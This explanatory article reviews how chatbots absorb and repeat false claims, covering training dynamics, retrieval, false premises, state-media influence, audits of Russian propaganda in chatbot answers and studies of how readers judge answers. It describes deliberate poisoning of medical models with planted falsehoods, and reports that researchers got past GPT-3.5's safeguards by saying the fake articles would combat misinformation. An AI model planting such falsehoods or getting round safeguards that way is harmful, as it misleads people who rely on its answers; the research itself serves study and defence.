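# Detecting false claims a language model has absorbed, and verifying chatbot answers

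## What it means for a chatbot to have absorbed a false claim

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let users converse with such a model, and often give it a web search tool. They answer most everyday questions correctly, but some of their mistakes come from training. A model has absorbed a false claim when it answers and reasons as if the claim were true, which can happen if enough of its training text presented the claim as true. Readers may find the error hard to detect, because the answer is fluent and asking again produces the same answer.

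Cake recipes usually call for an oven at about 350°F. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a language model to treat 450°F as the standard temperature. This claim is a useful example because it is easy to see why it is wrong and how following it would affect a cake.

### How a fact gets into the weights

Strictly speaking a language model is a function, as Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out. A sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) goes in, and out comes a probability for every token that might follow. In between lies arithmetic with billions of stored numbers, the model's weights or parameters. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a procedure runs through the text, has the model predict each next token, and nudges the weights so that the token that really came next gets a slightly higher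 probability. At no point does anyone enter a fact. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) accordingly treats factual question-answering as a conditional probability, p(answer | question). On that account a model knows the right oven temperature if

p("350°F" | "What temperature does a cake need?")

is high, and it has absorbed the false claim if "450°F" has taken that place.

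In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used partly trained versions of OLMo, a model whose makers publish its training data and intermediate stages. They added passages about invented subjects, including a government of Mars, to the training text and tracked the probability of the key words after every update. The probability jumped just after the model was trained on a passage, then fell as training continued on other text. When the model was given a passage ten times, a hundred updates apart, the small gains accumulated. Word-for-word repeats produced larger jumps and faster forgetting than reworded versions, but both reached about the same level by the end of the experiment. The model therefore retains what recurs in its training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) is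 consistent with this, finding that the number of times a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it.

Pretraining does not check whether a claim is true. If a page says "450°F" where the correct figure is "350°F", pretraining still raises the probability of "450°F". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe this as "garbage in, garbage out", and add that later stages of training remove some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

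A model's parametric memory is what it can produce from its weights alone, without looking anything up. It has no index. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) compares training to lossy compression and uses "knowledge" to mean information detached from the wording in which it arrived. The identity of the source document is lost along with the wording. Each weight is the sum of an enormous number of small adjustments prompted by unrelated documents, and nobody can recover each document's contribution from the total. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) describes facts as spread over billions of opaque parameters, which makes any single fact hard to inspect, verify or update. Attribution details are often lost even earlier, as documents enter the training pipeline, according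 to audits cited in *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026).

With some effort, researchers can train a model to link a fact to the document it came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, used synthetic data, tied an identifier to each training document and then taught the model to cite it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used Wikipedia, ordinary web pages and scientific papers. They found that simply appending a title to each document mostly helped with passages the model had memorised verbatim. For facts the model paraphrased or combined, they had to generate extra training questions that went from title to fact and from fact to title. This raised citation precision by up to 30 percentage points.

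Without such training, a model that gives a reference from memory is predicting text, as it does in the rest of its answer. Huang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 86 percent of such references, and in one case up to 91.4 percent, were fictitious. The models in those studies are now old, but a user who asks an ordinary model where it learned about the 450°F oven still gets newly composed text that isn't based on any record of the source.

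### What retrieval adds

Retrieval means fetching web pages or other documents at the time of answering and giving them to the model along with the question, so the relevant probability becomes p(answer | question, pages). *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that this does not change the model's weights. A good page can therefore correct one answer while leaving the absorbed claim in place for later ones.

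Users do not always know whether a chatbot retrieved pages for an answer. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, ChatGPT may search the web on its own, depending on the question, or the user can select search manually. Answers that use search may carry citations. OpenAI describes a Sources panel that lists the cited pages and other relevant links, so a page can appear there without having contributed to the answer. An answer's provenance is its origin, either a retrieved page or parametric memory. A citation is only weak evidence of provenance, because a model can write from memory first and attach a fitting page afterwards (post-rationalisation).

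### Four routes to 450°F

Suppose a chatbot's answer gives 450°F as the baking temperature for a cake. At least four different faults could have produced that answer, and the wording may be the same in every case.

If the model has absorbed the claim, it will use 450°F whenever the subject comes up, including in a second conversation, a full recipe, or a conversion to Celsius. Repeating the question only confirms that the model is consistent. The check has to come from outside the chatbot, such as from a few cookbooks or from someone with access to the model's weights or training data.

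A chatbot may instead have no settled answer and produce one anyway. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the word confabulation only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib gives the right protein variant on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A chatbot confabulating a cake's baking temperature might say 450°F in one conversation, 375°F in the next and 325°F after that, so asking again in a new conversation is enough to expose the problem.

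Confabulation is most likely for facts that the training text hardly mentions, so cakes are an unlikely subject for it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. By their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Oven temperatures are common in training text, so a consistent answer of 450°F is evidence against confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly distinguish such consistent errors, learned from bad training data, from the confabulations their method detects.

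Perhaps the search returned a bad page. The model's weights favour 350°F, but the top result is a blog that gives 450°F, and the chatbot repeats that figure and cites the blog. Checking the citation won't reveal the error, because the blog does contain the claim. It helps to judge the blog itself and look for sources that don't depend on it. Asking again with search turned off can also help, since without the blog the chatbot should go back to answering 350°F.

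Finally, the user may have supplied the error. Suppose someone writes that the oven is at 450°F, as usual for cakes, and asks how long the sponge should stay in. The chatbot replies with a number of minutes and doesn't correct the false premise, though it might well have given 350°F if asked what temperature to use. One can check for this by asking about the assumption separately, in neutral terms. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025), in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, tested 15 models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 generation on questions such as how far from a 5G tower one should live to avoid its radiation. Every model did worse when the false claim was assumed in the question than when the model was asked about the claim directly.

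These faults can combine, so a check may not isolate a single cause. A model may accept a false premise both because the user stated it and because the model has absorbed the claim. If the neutral question also brings 450°F, the user's wording was at most part of the cause. The blog that misled the search may also end up in a later model's training data.

### What "believes" means

Researchers often write that a model "believes" a claim it has absorbed. In behavioural terms, this can mean that the model uses the claim across different tasks and defends it against objections. For the cake claim, Slocum and colleagues check whether the model writes 450°F into code for a smart oven, and whether its estimate of bakeries' equipment budgets accounts for the effect of the hotter setting on an oven's lifespan. Neither task supplies the temperature, so a model that could only repeat the claim would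 not pass these tests. They add a third condition, that the model process the claim internally in a similar way to true statements, which only people with access to the model can check.

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. Shanahan ties the concept of belief to behaviour and distrusts flat statements about what a thing "is" or "is not". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, found that the field lacked a rigorous conceptual foundation for belief in language models, and proposed conditions for counting a representation as belief-like.

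In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether the concept of belief helps predict what a model will do, without settling whether models really have beliefs. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 different questions or decisions. They inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put the responses in the right order in roughly 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

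Those judgements were about uncertain cases described in the prompt, so the result is only indirect evidence about facts retained from training. It does suggest that "belief" is a fair shorthand for predicting what the strongest models will do. Smolin and Wilder also found that the inferred belief can shift while a model reasons through a problem, so one conversation may not be representative of the model. The behavioural sense is enough for someone checking an answer, because it indicates where else the 450°F figure is likely to appear.

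### How to read a detector's score

Every check makes two kinds of error. A false alarm flags a sound answer, and a missed case lets a faulty one through. The value of a flag also depends on the base rate, which is how common the fault is among all the items under examination. Take a detector that catches 80 percent of false answers and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones, and run it on 10,000 answers:

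| False answers among 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 800 | 67% |
| 200 | 160 | 40 | 980 | 14% |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 998 | 1.6% |

The detector is the same in every row. Low base rates like the one in the last row occur in practice. Guo and colleagues estimated that only 1 in 500 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations, were related to misinformation. They tried GPT-4 as a filter, but its accuracy was below 3 percent, so they used keywords and reading instead. After more than 26,000 conversations and 180 hours of work, they had 309 usable questions.

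Many detectors give a score instead of a verdict and leave the cut-off to the user. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a way to evaluate the scores without choosing a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose a detector gives two false answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one sound answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5 on average. The repeated-question method of Farquhar and colleagues averaged an AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model.

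AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so the detector in the table would have the same AUROC in all three rows, even though nearly every flag in the last row is a false alarm. AUROC also combines different kinds of error into one score. Farquhar and colleagues scored their method against all wrong answers, including consistent errors from training. On such a test, a method that looks for disagreement between attempts can do well overall and still rank a wrong answer the model gives consistently, such as 450°F, among the correct ones.

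### Four questions to ask of an answer

A user who doubts a chatbot's answer can ask four separate questions: whether the answer is true, whether the cited page contains the same claim, whether the answer came from that page, and whether the model has absorbed other false claims like it.

A yes to one of these questions does not guarantee a yes to the next. The 450°F answer that follows the blog is supported by its citation and did come from the cited page, but it is false. An answer of 350°F is true even if the page it cites deals only with bread. It may also cite a good cake recipe that had no influence on the figure, which does no harm until the user places the same trust in a citation for something the model has wrong.

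The last question concerns more than the answer on the screen, and it is the hardest to settle from a chat window. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, the training documents that gave the false oven temperature also recommended frozen butter, a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract, and vinegar and boiling water in the batter. A cook who caught the wrong temperature would still have had to find the other errors.

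## How false claims enter models, and how often they come out

Slocum and colleagues planted the false claim about the 450°F oven themselves, so they knew what to look for. Nobody has a list of the false claims a commercial chatbot has absorbed. Researchers have studied what happens when slanted or false text gets into a training set, and auditors have measured how often chatbots repeat false claims already known to fact-checkers. In 2025 the auditors' figures ranged from 5 to 35 percent of answers, and much of that difference probably comes from which questions they chose.

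### State media in the training text

Governments that control the press also shape a good deal of the text that models learn from. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of how this affects a model's answers. They measured how favourable the answers were to governments. Their percentages are not rates of false claims, because an answer can be favourable to a government by leaving out criticism, without containing a false sentence. The studies are relevant here because they trace how text on the web changes a model's answers.

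The first study searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training set built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers compared its documents with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They scored similarity by shared five-word sequences, from 0 (none shared) to 1 (all shared), and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. More than 3.1 million of the about 189 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent.

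That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the text.

Unlike CulturaX, the training data for ChatGPT and Claude isn't public. For the second study, the team therefore took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state material, gave commercial models the first ten words of each, and checked whether they produced something very close to the rest. The models did this for between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. A model that completes such a phrase has probably seen it in training, but that doesn't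 mean the model treats it as true.

To test whether such text changes answers, the team used Llama 2 13b, an open-weight model (one whose weights researchers can download) that had seen very little Chinese. They trained it further on one kind of Chinese document at a time: news scripted by the state, other news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or general web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 percent of the time when asked about China in Chinese, compared with the 50 percent expected if training had no effect. The other documents also made answers more favourable, but less strongly. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model switched from calling China an autocracy to calling it a democratic country.

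The figure of 6,400 may not carry over to commercial models, because the model in the experiment was trained on those articles last. Waight and colleagues point out that recent text tends to affect a model more than earlier text, and the invented facts used by Chang and colleagues also faded once training moved on to other material. In a commercial model, the same articles would be scattered among a vast number of others. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, and that it shifts them further than other state-controlled news on similar subjects, but it doesn't show how many articles would produce the same shift in ChatGPT.

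With commercial models, the team could change only the prompt, so they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and in English. They then translated the answers so that nine human raters could not tell which language each had come from. The raters judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China and 52.8 percent of the time for questions about other subjects, which is close to the 50 percent expected by chance. The gap remained in a fifth study, which used questions from real users and a language model as the judge.

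The sixth study compared 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its language. In countries with less press freedom, GPT and Claude models tended to give answers more favorable to the government in the local language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or the English answers were slightly more favorable.

Press freedom correlates with many other features of a country, and Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive alone. The models they tested were also out of date by the time the paper appeared. They reran the country comparison on GPT-5.5, this time with 38 countries, and report in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that the pattern held. They add that they have no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence models in the past. If they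 are right, this result required no attack on a model, because crawlers picked up what governments were repeating to their own citizens.

### Planting medical falsehoods

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced a small share of The Pile, a popular collection of training text, with invented medical articles containing outright falsehoods, then trained new models on the result. They used GPT-3.5-turbo to write the articles. According to the paper's supplement, they got past its safeguards by telling it that the articles would help to combat misinformation, and 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

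The researchers then gave the clean and poisoned models openings such as the name of a medical concept followed by "treatment" or "risks", and read hundreds of the resulting passages. The smallest share of poisoned training tokens that significantly raised the rate of harmful passages was 0.001 percent, in a model with 4 billion parameters. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes the paper as saying that one million tokens out of 100 billion, or 2,000 articles about vaccines, cost $5 and increased harmful content by 4.8 percent. Tangermann's headline adds that the whole thing becomes compromised, which is too strong for an increase of that size, though it is worrying that so little text was needed.

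Standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the damage. The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones on tests such as MedQA, which draws its questions from medical licensing exams. Most of these tests are multiple choice, and the tester counts the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer.

Exams like these could easily miss planted claims. The false articles dealt with a short list of concepts, while one of the exams, MedMCQA, covers more than 2,000 healthcare topics, so few questions are likely to touch the planted material. Even on those questions, the score changes only if the model comes to favor the false option over the right one. Models this small may also have been close to guessing from the start, which would have left their scores little room to fall. A developer could truthfully report good exam results for a model that gives dangerous advice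 about one vaccine, and someone would have to ask about that vaccine and read the answer to catch the problem.

Alber and colleagues tried telling the model to keep to the best evidence, giving it a relevant abstract from the medical database PubMed, and training a poisoned model further on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these remedies significantly reduced the harmful output. However, the models only continued text, without the later training that teaches modern chatbots to follow instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that models with that training might respond differently. They had more success with a screen that compares a model's output with a database of medical relationships.

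### The dispute over "LLM grooming"

To repeat this on a commercial model, an attacker would only have to put pages online and wait for a crawler to collect them. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, calls this "LLM grooming" and suspects that a Russian operation named Pravda ("truth") is doing it. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, Pravda consists of about 150 websites and published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It reposts material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than writing its own.

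NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims 33 percent of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives the full split: 33.5 percent of answers repeated the claim, 48.2 percent debunked it, and 18.2 percent were inconclusive.

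Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, thought this alarm was overdone. They objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, had used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and had grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The breakdown in The Decoder partly answers the last objection, since it counts debunking separately. But without the classification rules, outsiders can't tell how NewsGuard classified answers that repeated a claim but hedged.

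The researchers used 13 prompts in their own test. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known claims that major media had already debunked, and five closely followed very specific stories on Pravda sites, down to names and places. On April 22, 2025, they put each prompt to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, then classified all 416 answers by hand.

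Only 21 answers, or 5 percent, supported the false claim. Gemini did so in 13.5 percent of its answers in both cities, or 14 of the 21. Its verdict also differed between repeats of the same prompt in 17 percent of comparisons, against 3 to 4 percent for the other three models. Some of Gemini's failures were therefore due to chance, and a user who asked again might have got a better answer.

Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, or 8 percent, nearly all of them from Copilot. Fourteen of these answers came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 from the prompts that followed Pravda stories, and none from the prompts about well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues take this as evidence for data voids, which are subjects with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate the search results. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda links should have turned up across all kinds of questions.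 Most of the answers with Pravda links did not endorse the claim, but about a third of those presented the Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports", which could easily leave a reader thinking that the matter was open.

The two explanations are less opposed than they sound. A network that reposts millions of articles will fill some data voids whether or not anyone targets them. Alyukov and colleagues grant that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it copies material regardless of what Western media have covered. Their argument is about intent. Either way, the risk for someone asking about an obscure claim is concentrated where reliable coverage is thin.

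Unlike the two audits, *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked at training data. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the English-language Pravda site and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. One monthly release of Common Crawl holds about 2 billion items, so even if a single release contained all 40,000 pages, they would make up 0.002 percent of it. Alber and colleagues did measurable damage with a share of the same order of magnitude, counted in tokens. But their false articles all dealt with a few medical concepts and were not filtered, whereas Pravda covers everything that Russian state media cover and has to pass developers' quality controls.

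DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from those pages. The model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, is a large open-weight model whose training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. DFRLab instead tested a January 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT that repeated a Kremlin falsehood about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Given the opening sentence, the model produced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times during 2023. It had also archived nearly 10,000 pages of "Reliable Russian News", a site belonging to another Russian campaign, but the same method recovered nothing from them.

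DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The model's recitation of the RT article is good evidence that the data contains some propaganda. But DFRLab tested only recitation, so its test doesn't show whether the model has absorbed the article's claim.

### The audits from 2024 to 2026

NewsGuard also runs a monthly audit of ten chatbots, which uses false claims from the news in general. NewsGuard (2025) compared August 2025 with a year earlier and announced that the rate of false answers had almost doubled, from 18 to 35 percent. The same release gives a broader failure rate, which adds the cases where a chatbot declined to answer. That rate fell from 49 to 35 percent. Subtraction gives the rest:

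| Response to a question about a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots had stopped refusing to answer, so they gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Among the questions they did answer, the false share rose from 26 percent (18 out of 69) to 35 percent, which is worse but much less than a doubling. Users get more correct answers as a result, but where a refusal would at least have led them to look elsewhere, they may now get a false answer that looks just like a true one.

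NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results. It sells data on news sources and false claims, and AI developers are among its intended customers. The release says the data are used to fine-tune models and provide guardrails for them. This interest is a reason to want the prompts and classification rules made public, as Alyukov and colleagues wanted for the March report, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

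The latest audits, from August 2026, reached different conclusions. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on those subjects. This slightly complicates the data-void account, because a published correction helps only if the chatbot finds it and gives it more weight than the pages that carry the claim.

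Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a more encouraging result from a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard. The questions used false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked them and were less likely than search engines to repeat falsehoods uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Many people see AI answers mainly in those summaries, so the chatbots' results may not reflect the answers they get.

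These figures can't be read as a trend, because the audits differ in their claims, chatbots and wording. False claims that states spread on purpose may well be easier to recognise than a fresh rumour about the royal family. Still, the NPR result suggests that NewsGuard's 35 percent is a poor guide to how a chatbot handles well-documented foreign propaganda in 2026.

### Why these audits cannot isolate absorbed claims

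The chatbots in these tests could generally search the web, so a false claim may have reached an answer in any of the four ways a chatbot could come to say 450°F. The auditor counts it as one false answer in each case.

Search can also hide an absorbed claim. Suppose an auditor asks two chatbots with search on about the same 100 false claims. The first has absorbed 20 of them. Accurate pages correct 15 of those, but inaccurate pages cause it to repeat 10 claims it hadn't absorbed, so it repeats 15 in total. The second has absorbed none but repeats 15 because of inaccurate pages. Both repeat 15 percent of the claims, but with search off, the first would repeat 20 percent and the second none.

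In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. The other 17 may have relied on different pages, on something the model had learned in training, or on the premise of the question. The researchers could not rule out that the models had made something up, though they thought it unlikely, partly because several chatbots made the same mistake on the same prompts. That agreement could equally be explained by a shared bad page or by shared training text.

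The date of a false claim sometimes shows how it reached a chatbot. A model cannot have absorbed a rumour that first appeared after its training data end, so a chatbot that repeats last week's false story got it from a web page or the user. Audits that draw on the month's news must contain many such stories, so they mostly test search and how the chatbot handles a false premise. An older claim, such as the one about biological laboratories in Ukraine, could have come from any of these sources. More of the ten chatbots probably searched the web in August 2025 than in August 2024. If so, NewsGuard's rates for those two months measure different mixtures of faults.

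Press coverage has blurred the distinction further. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that Pravda was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented the same audit as evidence that the articles had entered the training data. The difference matters because a developer can block a bad site from search in an afternoon, but a claim already in the weights stays there until someone retrains the model.

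### From an audit's rate to a user's risk

An audit's rate measures how often a chatbot goes wrong when someone asks it about a claim known to be false. Guo and colleagues estimate that only 1 in 500 WildChat conversations were related to misinformation. If chatbots repeated the false claim in 35 percent of those conversations, they would do so in roughly 7 of every 10,000 conversations overall. At the 5 percent rate that Alyukov and colleagues found, it would be roughly 1 in 10,000.

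These numbers are rough. WildChat's users may not ask what other people ask, and few people word a question the way an auditor does. But even if the true figure were several times higher, false claims would still be so rare that if someone checked everything with the detector in the earlier table, nearly every flag would be a false alarm.

Individual users' rates can also differ greatly from an average like this. Someone who mostly asks for recipes and spreadsheet help will rarely encounter a claim of this kind, while someone who asks a chatbot about every obscure social media story they follow on the war in Ukraine will encounter them at a rate much closer to the auditors'. It makes sense to reserve checking for contested news, medical advice and topics with little reliable coverage.

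None of this gives a rate for errors like the 450°F oven, because every one of these audits starts from a list of claims already identified as false. If a model has absorbed a false claim that no fact-checker has noticed, that error isn't counted in either the 5 percent or the 35 percent figure.

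## What readers notice in an answer

Unlike the auditors, someone using a chatbot usually doesn't know beforehand which claims are false, and often only reads the answer. In experiments, people who judge an answer from its text alone tell right from wrong only slightly better than chance. Most of these experiments tested other kinds of error, and absorbed false claims are probably harder to spot.

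### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, gave 122 people exam and trivia questions, each with an answer and an explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o. Each person read 40 answers and estimated how likely each was to be right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore held a good deal of information about reliability that readers could not get from the text.

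On the exam questions, participants also trusted the answers too much. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of them right. Participants still chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, their own answers were right 33 percent of the time, slightly less often than the answers they had rejected, which were right 39 percent of the time.

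*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, using answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on subjects such as health, law and finance. On a five-point scale of accuracy, 599 people in the United States rated the true answers about 0.8 points higher than the false ones. Each person saw as many true answers as false, and the overall average was 3.5, so the false answers must have averaged about 3.1, just above the middle of the scale. Participants noticed a difference but, on average, did not reject the false answers. They also had to rate accuracy after every answer, which invites doubt, so people who read an answer because they need it probably notice less.

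Some participants saw a chatbot that sometimes refused to answer. They were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Nahar and colleagues point out that a developer who trains a model on users' preferences could therefore teach it to guess.

### Length, explanations and tone

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write the same answer in different ways. The versions opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and their explanations ranged from about a hundred words to none. Readers' confidence closely followed the wording. Readers were also more confident in longer answers, but the extra text did not help them tell right from wrong. The AUROC was effectively the same for the long explanations (0.54) and for a bare statement of about nine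 words (0.57).

Explanations can also make people rely more on an answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, where they asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them answers from an invented chatbot called Theta.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, however, and people relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with no explanation. Three explanations are a small sample, but readers can find contradictions without outside help, so they are worth looking for in any long answer. They will seldom expose an absorbed claim, because a model that treats 450°F as the normal temperature can give a coherent explanation of why a cake needs it.

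### Warnings and hedges

A general warning seems to help a little. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people judged true answers, answers with minor errors and answers with major ones. A warning that the content might be inaccurate improved their detection of false answers without making them significantly more suspicious of true ones. But people rated answers with minor errors as more truthful than answers with major ones, and a single wrong number in an otherwise sound recipe would count as minor. People may also stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer for months, which a short experiment can't show.

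Marking the doubtful passages is a more specific approach. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI answers taken from Google to 4,927 American adults. Some answers had orange highlighting where the model had low confidence, and others had both orange and green, with green marking high confidence. Both versions lowered trust. If readers react to the colour itself rather than to what it means, highlighting makes them warier without helping them find the doubtful passages.

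Hedges in plain words are easier to understand, and they may prompt readers to check the answer. In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, participants opened the source for 70 percent of answers that included "I'm not sure" and for 30 percent of those that didn't. Only six people took part, so the result does little more than justify a proper experiment.

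To estimate what would happen if a model's hedges matched its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed only the cases from their second experiment in which the two happened to match. Readers in those cases were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate.

This remedy works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. The model is not less confident in a false claim it has absorbed, so matching the wording to its confidence would attach "I am sure" to 450°F. A reader who had learned to rely on the hedges would then have more reason to believe the false figure.

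Nahar and colleagues found that when a chatbot occasionally refused to answer, admitting that it couldn't, this made no difference to how accurate people thought its other answers were.

### Does knowing the subject help?

Readers who already know the right answer are probably better at spotting a false one, but none of these experiments compared experts and novices on the same false answers, so the size of the benefit is unclear. General education is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Li and Aral found that people with a college degree trusted AI answers more than people without one, as did people who had worked in technology. Their experiment didn't test whether people could spot errors, but it gives no reason to think that these groups are more suspicious.

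The best evidence on subject knowledge comes from watching people at work. *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, 2026) reports on 16 academic researchers who spent half an hour using a chatbot for a task of their own while thinking aloud, then answered questions about what they had done. They tended to check when an answer clashed with something they knew. One noticed that a summary said GPT-4 where the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that handles images, but ignored the error because it didn't matter for the task. Researchers checked selected points in summaries of papers they knew, but often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking.

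Unfamiliar material should be checked more carefully, as several of the researchers said, but in practice they found nothing in it to object to. One said she had never heard of the phrase "participatory impact" and concluded that it was "I guess, useful". Familiarity could also discourage checking. Another researcher, who was collecting ideas for a proposal, recognised a concept and its originator in the answer and built on them without checking further.

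The interviews also help explain why people who value accuracy still skip the check. Six of the researchers put off checking until they used the information in their own work, and Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that they may never get to that point. Checking was also laborious. Some links led to the wrong page, and one researcher received references that did not exist. Searching a paper for the chatbot's phrase could fail because the chatbot had reworded the original.

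Answers often opened by restating the question and then listed sources with promising titles. The researchers had to read the sources to discover that they dealt with something else. Visani Scozzi and colleagues call this the "illusion of relevance". A successful check could also mislead. After finding one quotation in the original paper, a participant accepted the next two without looking them up.

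Sixteen participants are too few to estimate a rate, and the observers could not see errors that participants accepted without comment. But academics check sources as part of their work, so if they let unfamiliar claims through, most other users probably do too.

### Citations that nobody opens

Many chatbot answers now include citations, which let readers check the claims but also make an answer look as if someone has already checked it.

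In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot based on GPT-4 ten questions of their own. Some participants got answers with no citations, some with one and some with five. For part of the group, the researchers replaced the links with random ones from other people's questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

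Participants could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (just under 10 percent) and gave those answers lower ratings. Seeing the address may have lowered their trust, or they may have looked because they were already suspicious. When participants looked at a random citation, they trusted the answer no more than one with no citations, so random citations seem to raise trust only when readers don't look at them.

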